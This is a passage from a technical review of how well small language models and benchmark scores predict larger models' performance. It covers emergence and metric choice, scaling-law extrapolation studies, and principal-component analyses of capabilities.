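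Part of the final drop, from shares to accuracy, occurs because accuracy on one question can only be 0 or 1, so it can't follow compute closely even if the model's behavior is perfectly regular. If eight models of increasing size answer a question and only the largest gets it right, the rank correlation is just 0.58. The 0-or-1 limit doesn't affect the larger drop at the third step, because shares vary continuously.

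Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues also argue that fluctuations in the wrong options do not average out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so the effects need not cancel. A forecaster therefore can't calculate a benchmark's accuracy from the average probability of the right option. If the right option had 40% of the probability on every question, accuracy would be 100% if the three wrong options split the rest evenly, and 0% if a single wrong option took it all.

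But average accuracy could rise smoothly if the share of questions on which a wrong option has the highest probability shrinks gradually. The study measures correlations on single questions, so they explain why it is hard to predict which questions a larger model will get right. They don't show that the average over a benchmark is equally hard to predict.

Using the raw probability of the right option avoids the problem of the wrong options, but it is further from what the benchmark measures. Wu and Lo calculated their continuous score for MMLU both ways, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.91 with shares and 0.87 with raw probabilities. A forecaster who predicts the raw probability still has to convert it into accuracy, and that conversion has to account for the wrong options.

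### Jumps that remain on finer scores

According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists think the mirage paper doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. One reason is that partial credit doesn't always remove a jump. Wei and colleagues rescored three emergent tasks with every metric BIG-bench provides for them, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which all reward partly right answers. The jumps remained on all three.

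Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reply that BLEU and ROUGE are themselves sharp metrics. BLEU multiplies the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, then takes the fourth root. If any share is zero, the score is zero. A three-word answer that matches the reference perfectly can therefore score zero, because it contains no run of four words.

This reply is less convincing for longer answers. If each token is right with probability s, a run of four is right with probability s⁴, and BLEU comes to roughly (s × s² × s³ × s⁴)^(1/4) = s^2.5. Raising s from 0.8 to 0.95 would then lift BLEU from 57% to 88%, and exact match on ten parts from 11% to 60%. BLEU exaggerates the change, but much less than exact match does. The reply also doesn't cover BLEURT, which uses a neural network to judge how close an answer is to the reference.

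Berti and colleagues object that the edit-distance curves for arithmetic are less regular than the word "smooth" suggests, and that no statistical test supports the claimed match with the mathematical model. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on which the mirage paper plots accuracy for the larger tests. On that axis, a rise from under 10% to almost 100%, which is a very large change for a user of the model, looks like one more step in a steady trend.

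Forecasters can use the logarithmic axis to check whether small models show a trend they could extend, and the linear axis to see when the ability becomes useful.

The most direct evidence that the metric does not cause every jump is a change that is sharp even in the loss. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on web text mixed with a small proportion of invented biographies. Below a critical proportion, the models memorised almost nothing from the biographies, even after each fact had appeared thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold. Gu and colleagues explain both thresholds by limited capacity, since a model uses its capacity where it reduces the loss most, and the biographies become worth learning only above a certain proportion or model size. Because the thresholds also appear in the loss on the biographies, changing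 the metric would not remove them. Du and colleagues also found that the bend on MMLU remained when they used continuous scores.

In a small test, Alpay and Alakkad blamed the metric too quickly. They gave nine models six problems, each with a two-part answer. Eight models solved none of the problems completely, and the ninth solved all six. Alpay and Alakkad attribute this jump to exact match hiding a gradual improvement, but the partial-credit scores jumped too, from at most 1 out of 6 for the other eight models to 6 out of 6 for the ninth. The comparison also doesn't show the effect of scale, because the ninth model, Qwen3 14B, is smaller than some of those that failed, such as Gemma 3 27B.

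### When only the whole answer counts

A finer score that reveals steady progress may still not measure what users care about. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 is one token away from the right answer but off by 7,000, while 9731 has two wrong digits but is off by only 7. Edit distance ranks 2724 higher, but anyone who needed an estimate would prefer 9731, and anyone who needed the exact sum, such as an accountant, could use neither. Similarly, Wei and colleagues considered exact match the only sensible metric for a word-unscrambling task, so they did not try partial-credit scores on it.

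Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and they know of no studies of whether people's judgments of quality have sharp thresholds. They argue for finer scores mainly because these help with forecasting. A jump in exact match can matter a lot in practice and still be predictable from steady progress on the parts of the answer.

A forecaster can extend the curve for s and then convert the result into exact match, but the conversion magnifies errors. Suppose the forecast for s is 93%, give or take two points. For an answer with ten parts, the predicted exact-match score could then be anywhere from 39% to 60%, even if the parts are independent. With a hundred parts, s = 99.0% gives a score of 37% and s = 99.5% gives 61%, so an error of half a point in s becomes an error of 24 points in exact match.

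## Controlled training runs: predicting larger models from smaller ones

The cleanest way to measure how well small models predict larger ones is to train a series of models with one recipe, fit a curve to the results of the smaller ones, and compare its predictions with the results of larger models left out of the fit. Because the data and training method stay the same, any error must come from the curve or from noise.

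### Predicting an average from six models

In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the web-text datasets C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They wanted to predict average error, the share of wrong answers averaged across tasks, with each task weighted equally.

Their method has two steps. The first formula gives a model's loss on held-out text from its training compute C and its ratio M of training tokens to parameters:

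L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a, b and η are fitted numbers. If M stays fixed, this is the familiar power law plus a constant. The second formula turns the loss into the average error:

Err = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a model with a very high loss, and k and γ are positive fitted numbers. Each time the loss falls by a fixed amount, the gap between ε and the model's error rate grows by the same factor. The formula doesn't level off near perfect scores, so it suits models whose scores are still far from perfect.

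Gadre and colleagues fitted the second formula to only six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. They used it to predict the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. Training it took more than 20 times as much compute as training the six smaller models combined. The table shows how far off the predictions were for the average over 17 tasks and for four individual tasks: grade-school science (ARC-Easy), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), science questions that draw on a set of facts (OpenBook QA), and HellaSwag.

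| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBook QA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

These are relative errors, not percentage points. If a model gets 30% of the answers wrong, a relative error of 80% means the forecast was either 54% or 6%.

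The forecast's 0.05% miss is partly luck. If the model's average error rate were 40%, that would be 0.02 points, but sampling alone would move the average by about 0.4 points on 17 tasks with 1,000 questions each. The forecast missed by 3.6% for a smaller model with much longer training (1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens), so "within about 4%" is a fairer summary of the method's accuracy.

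The forecast also depended heavily on one model. Training the 1.4-billion-parameter model took nearly nine tenths of the compute behind the second formula, and without it the forecast on RedPajama was off by 10.64% instead of 0.05%. Predicting the larger models' loss to within 0.7% took only five models and a total of 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute for the error forecast.

### Which tasks entered the average

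Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a suite of 46, keeping only those on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored ten or more points above chance, to measure signal rather than noise. Five of the 17 are BIG-bench tasks. MMLU did not qualify because the models scored close to chance on it.

This rule favors tasks that are already improving at a small scale, which should make the average easier to predict. An earlier version of the paper, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), also tests other rules. The prediction error was still below 3% for the average over all 46 tasks. Stricter rules also worked until they left only a handful of tasks, and then the errors rose sharply. This is what one would expect if the forecast is accurate because it averages over many tasks.

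The result for all 46 tasks doesn't mean that the 29 excluded tasks are predictable, because a task on which every model guesses adds an easily predicted constant to the average. An average is harder to predict when many tasks rise above chance level somewhere between the small models and the large one. Probably few tasks did so here, and Gadre and colleagues leave tests such as MMLU, on models that can do them, to future work.

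### Eighteen of the same 46 tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the same 46 tasks and looked at each one separately. They plotted scores against the loss on held-out text and sorted the curves into six types:

- Predictable: the score follows a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as the exponential in the second formula above.
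- Inverse: the score gets worse as the loss falls.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changes direction along the way.
- Noisy: the score improves, but the models scatter widely around the trend.
- Trendless: the score has no visible relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: the score stays flat and then climbs, so a sigmoid describes it better.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable. The other 28 were spread over the remaining five types.

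The average can be predictable even when most of the tasks in it are not, because misses on single tasks partly cancel out. The median of the 12 single-task misses in the table above is about 17%. If 17 tasks had independent misses of that size and similar error rates, the miss on their average would be about 4%, close to the worst that Gadre and colleagues observed. The average can therefore be predicted this accurately without any special regularity in the tasks. A developer could forecast a planned model's average score this way, but not its score on a task of particular interest.

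Lourie and colleagues judged the shapes of the curves and did not measure how far an extrapolation would have missed, so the 39% is not a success rate for forecasts. The figure also depends on the range of models. Scores that look trendless up to 6.9 billion parameters may start to rise at a larger size, and a breakthrough task may look trendless if only the smaller models are included.

### How the setup changes a trend

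A task can even change type when a different group trains and tests the models. Lourie and colleagues compared the scores with those from DataDecide, a collection of small models trained on many datasets. They measured the loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints on C4 so that they could plot both sets of models on the same horizontal axis, and they plotted the ten tasks that the two projects share.

Three tasks behaved differently in the two projects. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in the first project, whose test software offers fewer answer options for it, but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, showed a trend in the first project but none in DataDecide, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one. MMLU improved in both, but the curves differed in shape and scatter. The projects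 also differed in architecture, prompts, the number of worked examples and whether the model had to choose a letter. This last difference alone can turn a gradual rise on MMLU into an abrupt one.

An odd curve can result from a simple error in the test software. For at least some of their runs, Gadre and colleagues used a version that had incorrect answer keys for another shared task, on social reasoning.

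The relationship between loss and benchmark score also depends on the text used to measure the loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured it on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same HellaSwag curve. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 looked much better at equal loss. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in the form of a conversation, switching to code reversed which training set looked better.

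The likely reason is that C4 contains little code. A model trained on it has a high loss on code however well it handles English, so it will do better on English tasks than a model trained on other data with the same loss on code. This is a serious problem for anyone comparing training sets, but less so for a developer who uses one training set and needs only a loss that falls steadily with compute.

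### Straight from compute to the score

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic about single benchmarks. In 130 training runs at Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, mostly web text with some code and mathematics. For a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they propose

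−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the chance-adjusted score, C is training compute, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. They estimated the chance level from ten very small models rather than from the number of options.

This is the same S-shaped curve that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo derived for exact match, with compute in place of model size. Krajewski and colleagues chose it because it fits the data, not because of a theory about errors in single tokens. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is steepest at a score of 37%, then rises more slowly.

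Suppose a benchmark's adjusted score is 20% at 10²⁰ FLOP and 40% at 10²¹. Then −log Q (with natural logarithms) falls from 1.61 to 0.92, a factor of 0.57. The extrapolation multiplies it by 0.57 again for each further tenfold increase in compute, which gives scores of 59% at 10²² FLOP and 74% at 10²³.

They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of held-out models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The mean absolute error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points. It was lowest on SciQ, a set of science exam questions (0.5 points), and highest on GSM8K (5.6). In the example above, a benchmark at 40% would gain about 16 points over such a step, so an error of two points would be small by comparison. The low error on SciQ is less impressive because the models already scored above 90% and had little left to gain.

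Each of these benchmarks is itself an average over many questions, as Krajewski and colleagues point out, so the smooth curves don't show that performance on individual questions improves smoothly.

The fit also excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance. This is sensible because low scores are noisy, but the method therefore can't forecast when a benchmark will rise above chance. A second series of runs used only C4 as training data. Scores on code and mathematics then stayed at chance, and only eight benchmarks rose more than ten points above it. The formula fitted those eight well, but the others provided no usable data for a fit.

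A formula with separate terms for model size (N) and training tokens (D), −log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β, covers different ratios of the two. Its predictions were off by 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included the largest models and the highest ratio.

### Broken scaling laws

A more flexible option is a broken scaling law, which Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2023. It is a power law whose exponent changes at some amount of compute d:

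Q = a + b × C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The exponent is −c₀ well below d, where the last factor is close to 1, and −(c₀ + c₁) well above d. The number f sets how gradual the change is. The formula has six numbers to fit instead of two, so it can follow many more shapes.

This flexibility did not help on average. Krajewski and colleagues found a mean error of 2.5 points for the broken law, against 2.0 for the simple one. Each was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks, but the broken law's largest errors were bigger, including 8.1 points on GSM8K and 5.6 on ARC-Easy. Extra parameters help when the small models' scores show a bend, but otherwise they can fit noise as if it were a bend. Neither formula can locate a bend that lies beyond the largest model in the fit.

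### One step or two

Gadre and colleagues use two-stage prediction, first predicting loss from compute and then score from loss. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 did the same, but used the loss on the right answers to the benchmark questions instead of the loss on general text. An advantage of this approach is that a forecaster can use models of different sizes and training lengths together in the second step, because Du and colleagues found that they often fall on one curve of score against loss.

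The drawback is that errors compound. Approximately,

error in score = error of the loss-to-score curve + slope of that curve × error in loss

If the score rises by six points for every 0.1 drop in loss, a loss forecast that is 0.03 too high makes the score forecast 1.8 points too low. An error in the second curve can add to this error or, if it has the opposite sign, cancel it.

Krajewski and colleagues compared two-stage and direct predictions on the same models. The two-stage predictions missed by 4.4 points on average with a straight line as the second step and by 4.7 with a sigmoid, while the direct formula missed by 1.5. They attribute the difference to errors compounding across the two stages, and write that the two-stage curves often fitted the small models better but extrapolated worse. However, their average R² on the fitted models was lower for the two-stage curves (0.94 and 0.97)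 than for the direct formula (0.99), which doesn't support the claim of a better fit. Some of the gap may therefore come from a poorly shaped second curve rather than from chaining two steps.

Separate evidence suggests that the second step, converting loss into task scores, is a large source of error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a sigmoid using the model's true later loss, which removed any error from the first step. Its predictions of single-task scores were still off by 3.56 points on average.

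### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Hu and colleagues used that sigmoid as a baseline for a different method. They trained a small neural network on 144 DataDecide runs to forecast a model's scores. After the first 20% of a new run, the network takes the scores so far and the probabilities that the model gives to about 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Its mean absolute error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the sigmoid.

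The sigmoid used the true loss but not the model's own earlier scores. Replacing it with a network that uses those scores produced about 90% of the improvement, and the token probabilities produced the remaining 10%. Early scores from the same run help a lot, but a developer deciding whether to train a model doesn't have them.

Of the 66 tasks, 57 are MMLU subjects, so the number of tasks is also less impressive than it sounds. If MMLU counts as one task, the errors are about 1.8 and 3.6 points. On MMLU, the sigmoid's error was 3.6 points, hardly better than the 3.9 points from simply repeating each subject's average score in the training runs. The network's error was 2.0 points.

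The network does seem clearly more accurate than the sigmoid on unfamiliar models. The sigmoid's error roughly quadrupled on models with other architectures and training data, including some with up to 12 billion parameters. The network also gives a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6% of them.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) replace the loss on general text with measures closer to the task. They record how well a model predicts each token of expert solutions, for example whether the expert's token is among the model's five most likely ones. Different ways of measuring and weighting this give 80 proxies. For each benchmark, they pick the proxy that extrapolated best within the early part of the training run.

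They tested this on one training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They used checkpoints up to step 80,000 to predict scores on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The mean error was 2.4 points with the proxies, 5.9 with the ordinary loss and 5.5 with a sigmoid in compute. The proxies gave the best predictions on only five of the ten benchmarks, but they avoided large errors. On HellaSwag, for example, the proxy was off by 0.3 points and the loss by 9.4.

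These curves map the proxy to the score, so a forecaster at step 80,000 would also need to predict the proxy's final value. Patel and colleagues extrapolated proxies in a separate test on harder benchmarks, but only to about four times the compute. They note that a single run can't show whether the same curves hold across model sizes.

Language models can also forecast training runs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the first 20% of each of 682 runs, along with the settings and code. On smooth loss curves, the best model's error was 66% lower than the error from repeating the last observed value, compared with 62% lower for the best curve-fitting method. The test covered losses and training rewards, not benchmark scores, and no method reliably identified runs that would later fail.

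### Small models that score near zero

The methods described so far are of little use when the small models score near zero, because many different curves then fit equally well, as with the smaller versions of GPT-3 on MMLU. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by making the benchmark easier in small steps. Two of their methods show the model part of a worked solution, either the beginning or the whole text with some words hidden, and vary the amount shown. In the third, a stronger model with access to the solution influences each token of the answer.

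They then fit one surface to all the scores, with x for the logarithm of training compute and H for the amount of help:

score = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁x + β₂H + β₃))

Here σ is the standard sigmoid, A and B are its upper and lower limits, and F is a floor for models that have not begun to improve. Inside the sigmoid, raising the amount of help, H, by 1 has the same effect as adding β₂/β₁ orders of magnitude of compute. A small model with help therefore reaches the part of the curve that only a large model reaches without it. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

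On GSM8K, they used the third method to fit this surface to models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, then predicted the score of a model with 10²³ FLOP. The forecast was within three points of the true score, 25.9%. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including models up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

This prediction spanned a thousandfold increase in compute, much more than in the other studies. Its accuracy depended on reducing noise by training most model sizes several times. Averaged over nine choices of which small models to include, the error was 3.3 points with these repeated runs and 10.2 points with only one run per size.

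Across several model families and three hard benchmarks, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Many of the ordinary sigmoid's large errors occurred when the small models scored near zero. In one such case, a sigmoid fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% on competition mathematics for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was three points off. However, the hinted method needs a worked solution to every problem.

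The GSM8K forecast applies to only one training recipe. The largest Apple models, whose training text was 10% mathematics, scored roughly 58% on GSM8K with less than half the compute used to train the model that scored 25.9%.

### Tuning the small models

Poor tuning, like noise between runs, can make small models misleading. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how much effort it takes to find good model settings, such as the learning rate. They fitted power laws for the loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested those laws on models with up to 268 million.

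When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable law. With 64, they found a law that extrapolated poorly, and with 256 they found an accurate one. Smaller models need more searching because fewer settings suit them. Only 7.9% of the settings brought a model with 4 million parameters close to its best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who does the same small amount of tuning at every size will therefore tend to underestimate how well small models can perform and overestimate how much performance improves with size. Given this, it seems to have been worthwhile for Gadre and colleagues to train 435 small models before choosing the four sizes they used to fit their curves.

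Good tuning alone doesn't make forecasts for much larger models reliable. When Lourie and colleagues (2026) estimated the same law from separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the fitted models but diverged farther away. They differed mainly in the constant E, the loss that remains with unlimited compute, which is hard to estimate from small models because their losses are far above it. In a two-stage forecast, an error in E would carry over into the predicted score.

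The study relies on the finding that models trained on the same text have similar abilities when their loss is equal, and it doesn't predict benchmark scores. A researcher can use this finding to compare two architectures by their loss without knowing what abilities a given loss will bring.

### Comparing the errors

| Study | What the forecast covered | How far beyond the fitted data | Size of the miss |
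|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Average over 17 tasks | Over 20 times the compute | 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate |
| Gadre and colleagues | Four single tasks | Over 20 times the compute | 2% to 82% of the error rate |
| Lourie and colleagues (2025) | Curve shapes of 46 single tasks | No forecast | 18 of 46 predictable |
| Krajewski and colleagues, direct | 12 single benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points |
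| Krajewski and colleagues, two-stage | Single benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 4.4 to 4.7 points |
| Hu and colleagues | 66 single tasks | From the first 20% of a run to the rest | 2.0 points |
| Patel and colleagues | 10 single benchmarks | 18 times as many steps in one run | 2.4 points |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | GSM8K | 1,000 times the compute | 3 points |
| Lourie and colleagues (2026) | Loss only | From 34 to 268 million parameters | No scores |

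The studies' prediction errors are not directly comparable. Gadre and colleagues report theirs relative to the error rate, so if the average error rate were 45%, a 2.9% prediction error would be 1.3 percentage points. The studies also differ in their benchmarks, extrapolation distances and starting scores.

Only the first row measures the error of an average over tasks. The studies with several benchmarks average the errors on the individual benchmarks instead. If a forecast is three points too high on one benchmark and three too low on another, the mean absolute error is three points, but the forecast of their average is exactly right. Forecasts with errors of about two points on single benchmarks could therefore still predict an average much more accurately. How much more accurately depends on whether the errors are independent, and a badly tuned set of small models could make all the forecasts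 too high or all of them too low.

All of these tests used models that already existed. The researchers left the larger models out of the fits, but they could still choose formulas, cut-offs and task lists after seeing the scores.

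## Comparisons across many released models

Training a series of models with one recipe is expensive, and few developers release more than a handful of sizes. A cheaper approach is to collect published scores for many developers' models and look for a common structure in the scores. This gives far more data points, but the models differ in training data, architecture and age as well as in compute.

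### What a principal component is

Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models (models that haven't been further trained to follow instructions) from 21 families. The scores came from eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval (a set of programming problems).

Each model has eight scores, and a principal component is a weighted sum of them. The first component uses the weights that spread the models out as widely as possible, and each later one does the same for the remaining variation. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in these scores, and the first three together account for about 97%.

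The first component resembles an average because the benchmarks rise together. Suppose that K benchmarks have the same spread and that every pair has the same positive correlation r. The best weights are then equal, so the first component ranks models exactly as their average score does, and

share of variation explained = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

For eight benchmarks with equal spread, the first principal component explains 12.5% of the variance if the benchmarks are unrelated and 80% if every pair has a correlation of 0.77. Real correlations vary, so the benchmarks' weights in the component vary too, but all the weights are positive if all the correlations are. Ruan and colleagues describe their first component as a weighted average of all the benchmarks. They did not rescale the benchmarks to the same spread, so the benchmarks on which models differ most have the most influence.

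The second component emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Both components capture differences between models that don't show in an average. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scores 77.7% on HellaSwag and 12.8% on HumanEval, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 scores 71.6% and 26.2%.

### From compute to components to scores

Ruan and colleagues assume that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into a few basic capabilities. For a model m in family f, let C be its training compute and S the list of its values on the three components. Then

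S ≈ θ_f × log C + ν_f

where θ_f is how fast each component rises with compute in that family, and ν_f is the family's starting level. Apart from a constant, the model's score on benchmark i is a weighted sum of the components, with weights γ_i that are the same for every family:

score on benchmark i ≈ γ_i · S

The score Y on some other task follows from the same components through a sigmoid:

ln(Y / (1 − Y)) ≈ β · S + α

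Here β and α are fitted to the task and shared by all families, so two models with the same components should get the same score on the task, even if one used ten times the compute. Substituting the first equation into the third gives an ordinary sigmoid in log compute for each family.

Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with log compute, with an R² above 0.9. An R² this high is easy to get with only a few models, and 16 of the 21 families have four or fewer. For example, if three models are equally spaced in log compute and the score rises by five points and then by ten, a straight line still has an R² of 0.96. Families with more sizes, such as Pythia and Meta's OPT with eight each, are better evidence.

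The first component also covers a wider range of models than any one benchmark. The smallest and largest OPT models, which differ 500-fold in size, score 26% and 27% on MMLU but 31% and 76% on HellaSwag. The strongest models score near the ceiling on HellaSwag, but their MMLU scores still differ. Ruan and colleagues found that the first component could be used to compare models across at least five orders of magnitude of compute.

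### Predicting emergent BIG-bench tasks

They tested whether the components could predict scores on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the last two tasks, they fitted the formula to the 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and used it to predict the other 30 models' scores.

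This limit made the test too easy for the arithmetic tasks, because many of the 47 models were already close to perfect on them. So Ruan and colleagues cut the limit to a quarter of its original value, about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and dropped GSM8K from the benchmarks used to compute the components. The new limit is close to the training compute at which GPT-3's arithmetic score jumped.

The predictions followed the rise in all four tasks, and with this many models the rise looked like a smooth sigmoid. Predictions from training compute were much worse, probably because models from different families differ in ability even at equal compute. Ruan and colleagues describe the models used for the fit as "only slightly above random". That small margin matters because scores at chance would not show where the rise begins.

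Using three components rather than the first alone gave the best predictions across the tasks, so a forecaster who knew only the models' average scores would have done worse. The prediction did not match the trend exactly on an additional task, transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet. Ruan and colleagues think this may be because the eight benchmarks don't cover that skill well.

They published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The predictions for the four tasks held up, so they had not simply tuned the formulas to the original 77 models.

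However, the formula predicts a model's subtraction score from its scores on other benchmarks, so the model must already exist. A developer planning a larger model would first have to extend the family's line to the new amount of compute, which makes this another two-stage forecast with compounding errors. The result shows that these abilities are closely related to others that improve earlier, but not that a developer can predict from compute alone when they will appear.

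Ruan and colleagues were surprised to find that training compute alone predicted mean chance-adjusted accuracy on BIG-bench Hard reasonably well, even across model families. They suggest that averaging over the tasks removed much of the noise. The main exception was Microsoft's Phi family, whose training text was partly synthetic.

### One factor or several

Other researchers have used factor analysis, which is similar to principal component analysis but models only the variation that tests share. According to Ruan and colleagues, an early analysis by Ilić found that one factor explained 85% of performance on two public leaderboards. In the revised paper, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591 reasonably distinct ones and found a general factor that explained a smaller share, 65.6% of the variation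 in 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for cognitive tests in people.

Nine of the 12 tests consist of MMLU questions, so they share a format and sometimes a subject. Three of them, covering different areas of knowledge, correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the similarity of the tests may have inflated the general factor. The general factor correlates at 0.54 with the number of parameters, so model size explains only part of it.

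*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten popular benchmarks. The paper treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) instead found three factors in results from HELM, a broad suite of language tasks. They interpret these factors as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Ruan and colleagues report that the three explain 82% of the variation. All three rose with model size, comprehension most strongly. But models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modeling, so an average over both would hide much of that difference.

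### Why the scores rise together

One explanation for the correlation is that the average tracks a real general capability, which improves with scale and helps with every task. Another is that developers improve everything at once. A larger model is usually also trained on more text, that text covers most of the tested subjects, and developers know which benchmarks their customers will look at. Similarity between the tests also adds to the correlation.

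A strong first component can't settle this, because its size depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose that a model's score on each of eight benchmarks is the sum of an effect of scale, common to all eight, and an independent effect specific to that benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the models vary widely in scale, so that the common effect has a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation between any two benchmarks is 0.8 and the first component explains 82.5% of the variance. If the models are similar in scale, so that the common effect has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation is 0.2 and the first component explains 30%, even though the benchmarks and the way models learn are the same.

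Separate skills can also produce a single factor. In the quantization model, every network learns unrelated skills in the same order, so the number it has learned determines all its scores. A factor analysis of those scores would show one dimension even though no skill helps with any other.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed 19 models' scores on five benchmarks and found that the first component explained 90% of the variation. It still explained 77% after he subtracted each benchmark's trend over release dates, so the correlation between benchmarks isn't only a matter of newer models being better at everything. But developers often release small and large models at the same time, so subtracting the trend doesn't remove the effect of scale.

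Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. He notes that the samples are too small to confirm this. Four models can yield at most three components, so the first always explains at least a third of the variation.

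His other evidence is that most correlations between the five benchmarks turn negative once the first component is removed, with a mean of −0.24. This would happen even without specialisation, because removing a first component in which five benchmarks have equal weights leaves a mean correlation of −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25. The two pairs that stayed clearly positive are more informative: competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and grade-school mathematics with programming.

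Changing a model's training is a more direct test than comparing finished models. Ruan and colleagues' data include an example, since Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further, mainly on code:

| | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 43.8% | 77.7% | 12.8% |
| Code Llama, 7 billion parameters | 31.1% | 60.8% | 33.5% |

Code Llama used about a quarter more compute in total, yet two of the three scores fell sharply. This would not happen if compute raised a general capability regardless of the training data, so the usual correlation depends at least partly on developers training on broad mixtures of text.

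Better evidence would come from many models with equal compute and deliberately different training data, tested on new tasks that no developer could have prepared for. If their scores on different tasks still rose and fell together, a general capability would be the better explanation. Ruan and colleagues took a small step in this direction by using ordinary benchmarks and weaker models to predict, accurately, how GPT-4 would do on two sets of agent tasks that require many rounds of action. But programming scores had a large weight in those predictions, so their accuracy may show only that the tasks require programming.

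Which explanation is right matters most to forecasters if developers change their methods. As long as developers keep improving everything together, forecasters can extrapolate the average under either explanation.

### How the reachable score shifts

Ruan and colleagues model the typical score for a given set of capabilities. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead ask how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, after whatever further training they choose. They used published scores for about 5,000 models and tested another 2,400 themselves, covering releases up to March 2026.

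The curve for each benchmark is a sigmoid in log compute, fitted so that 98% of models should fall below it. The fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data. The single best score was not used because it may reflect luck or tuning to the benchmark. One model based on the smallest Llama 3.2, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-bench Hard, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%.

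They tested whether the curves shift over time by fitting them to the models from one period and checking them against those from the next. The periods ended in June, September and December 2024 and March 2025.

| Benchmark | Reachable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change between periods |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Some early rise |
| BIG-bench Hard | 70.0% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 56.3% | Little |
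| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 53.9% | Clear rise |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5% | Little |
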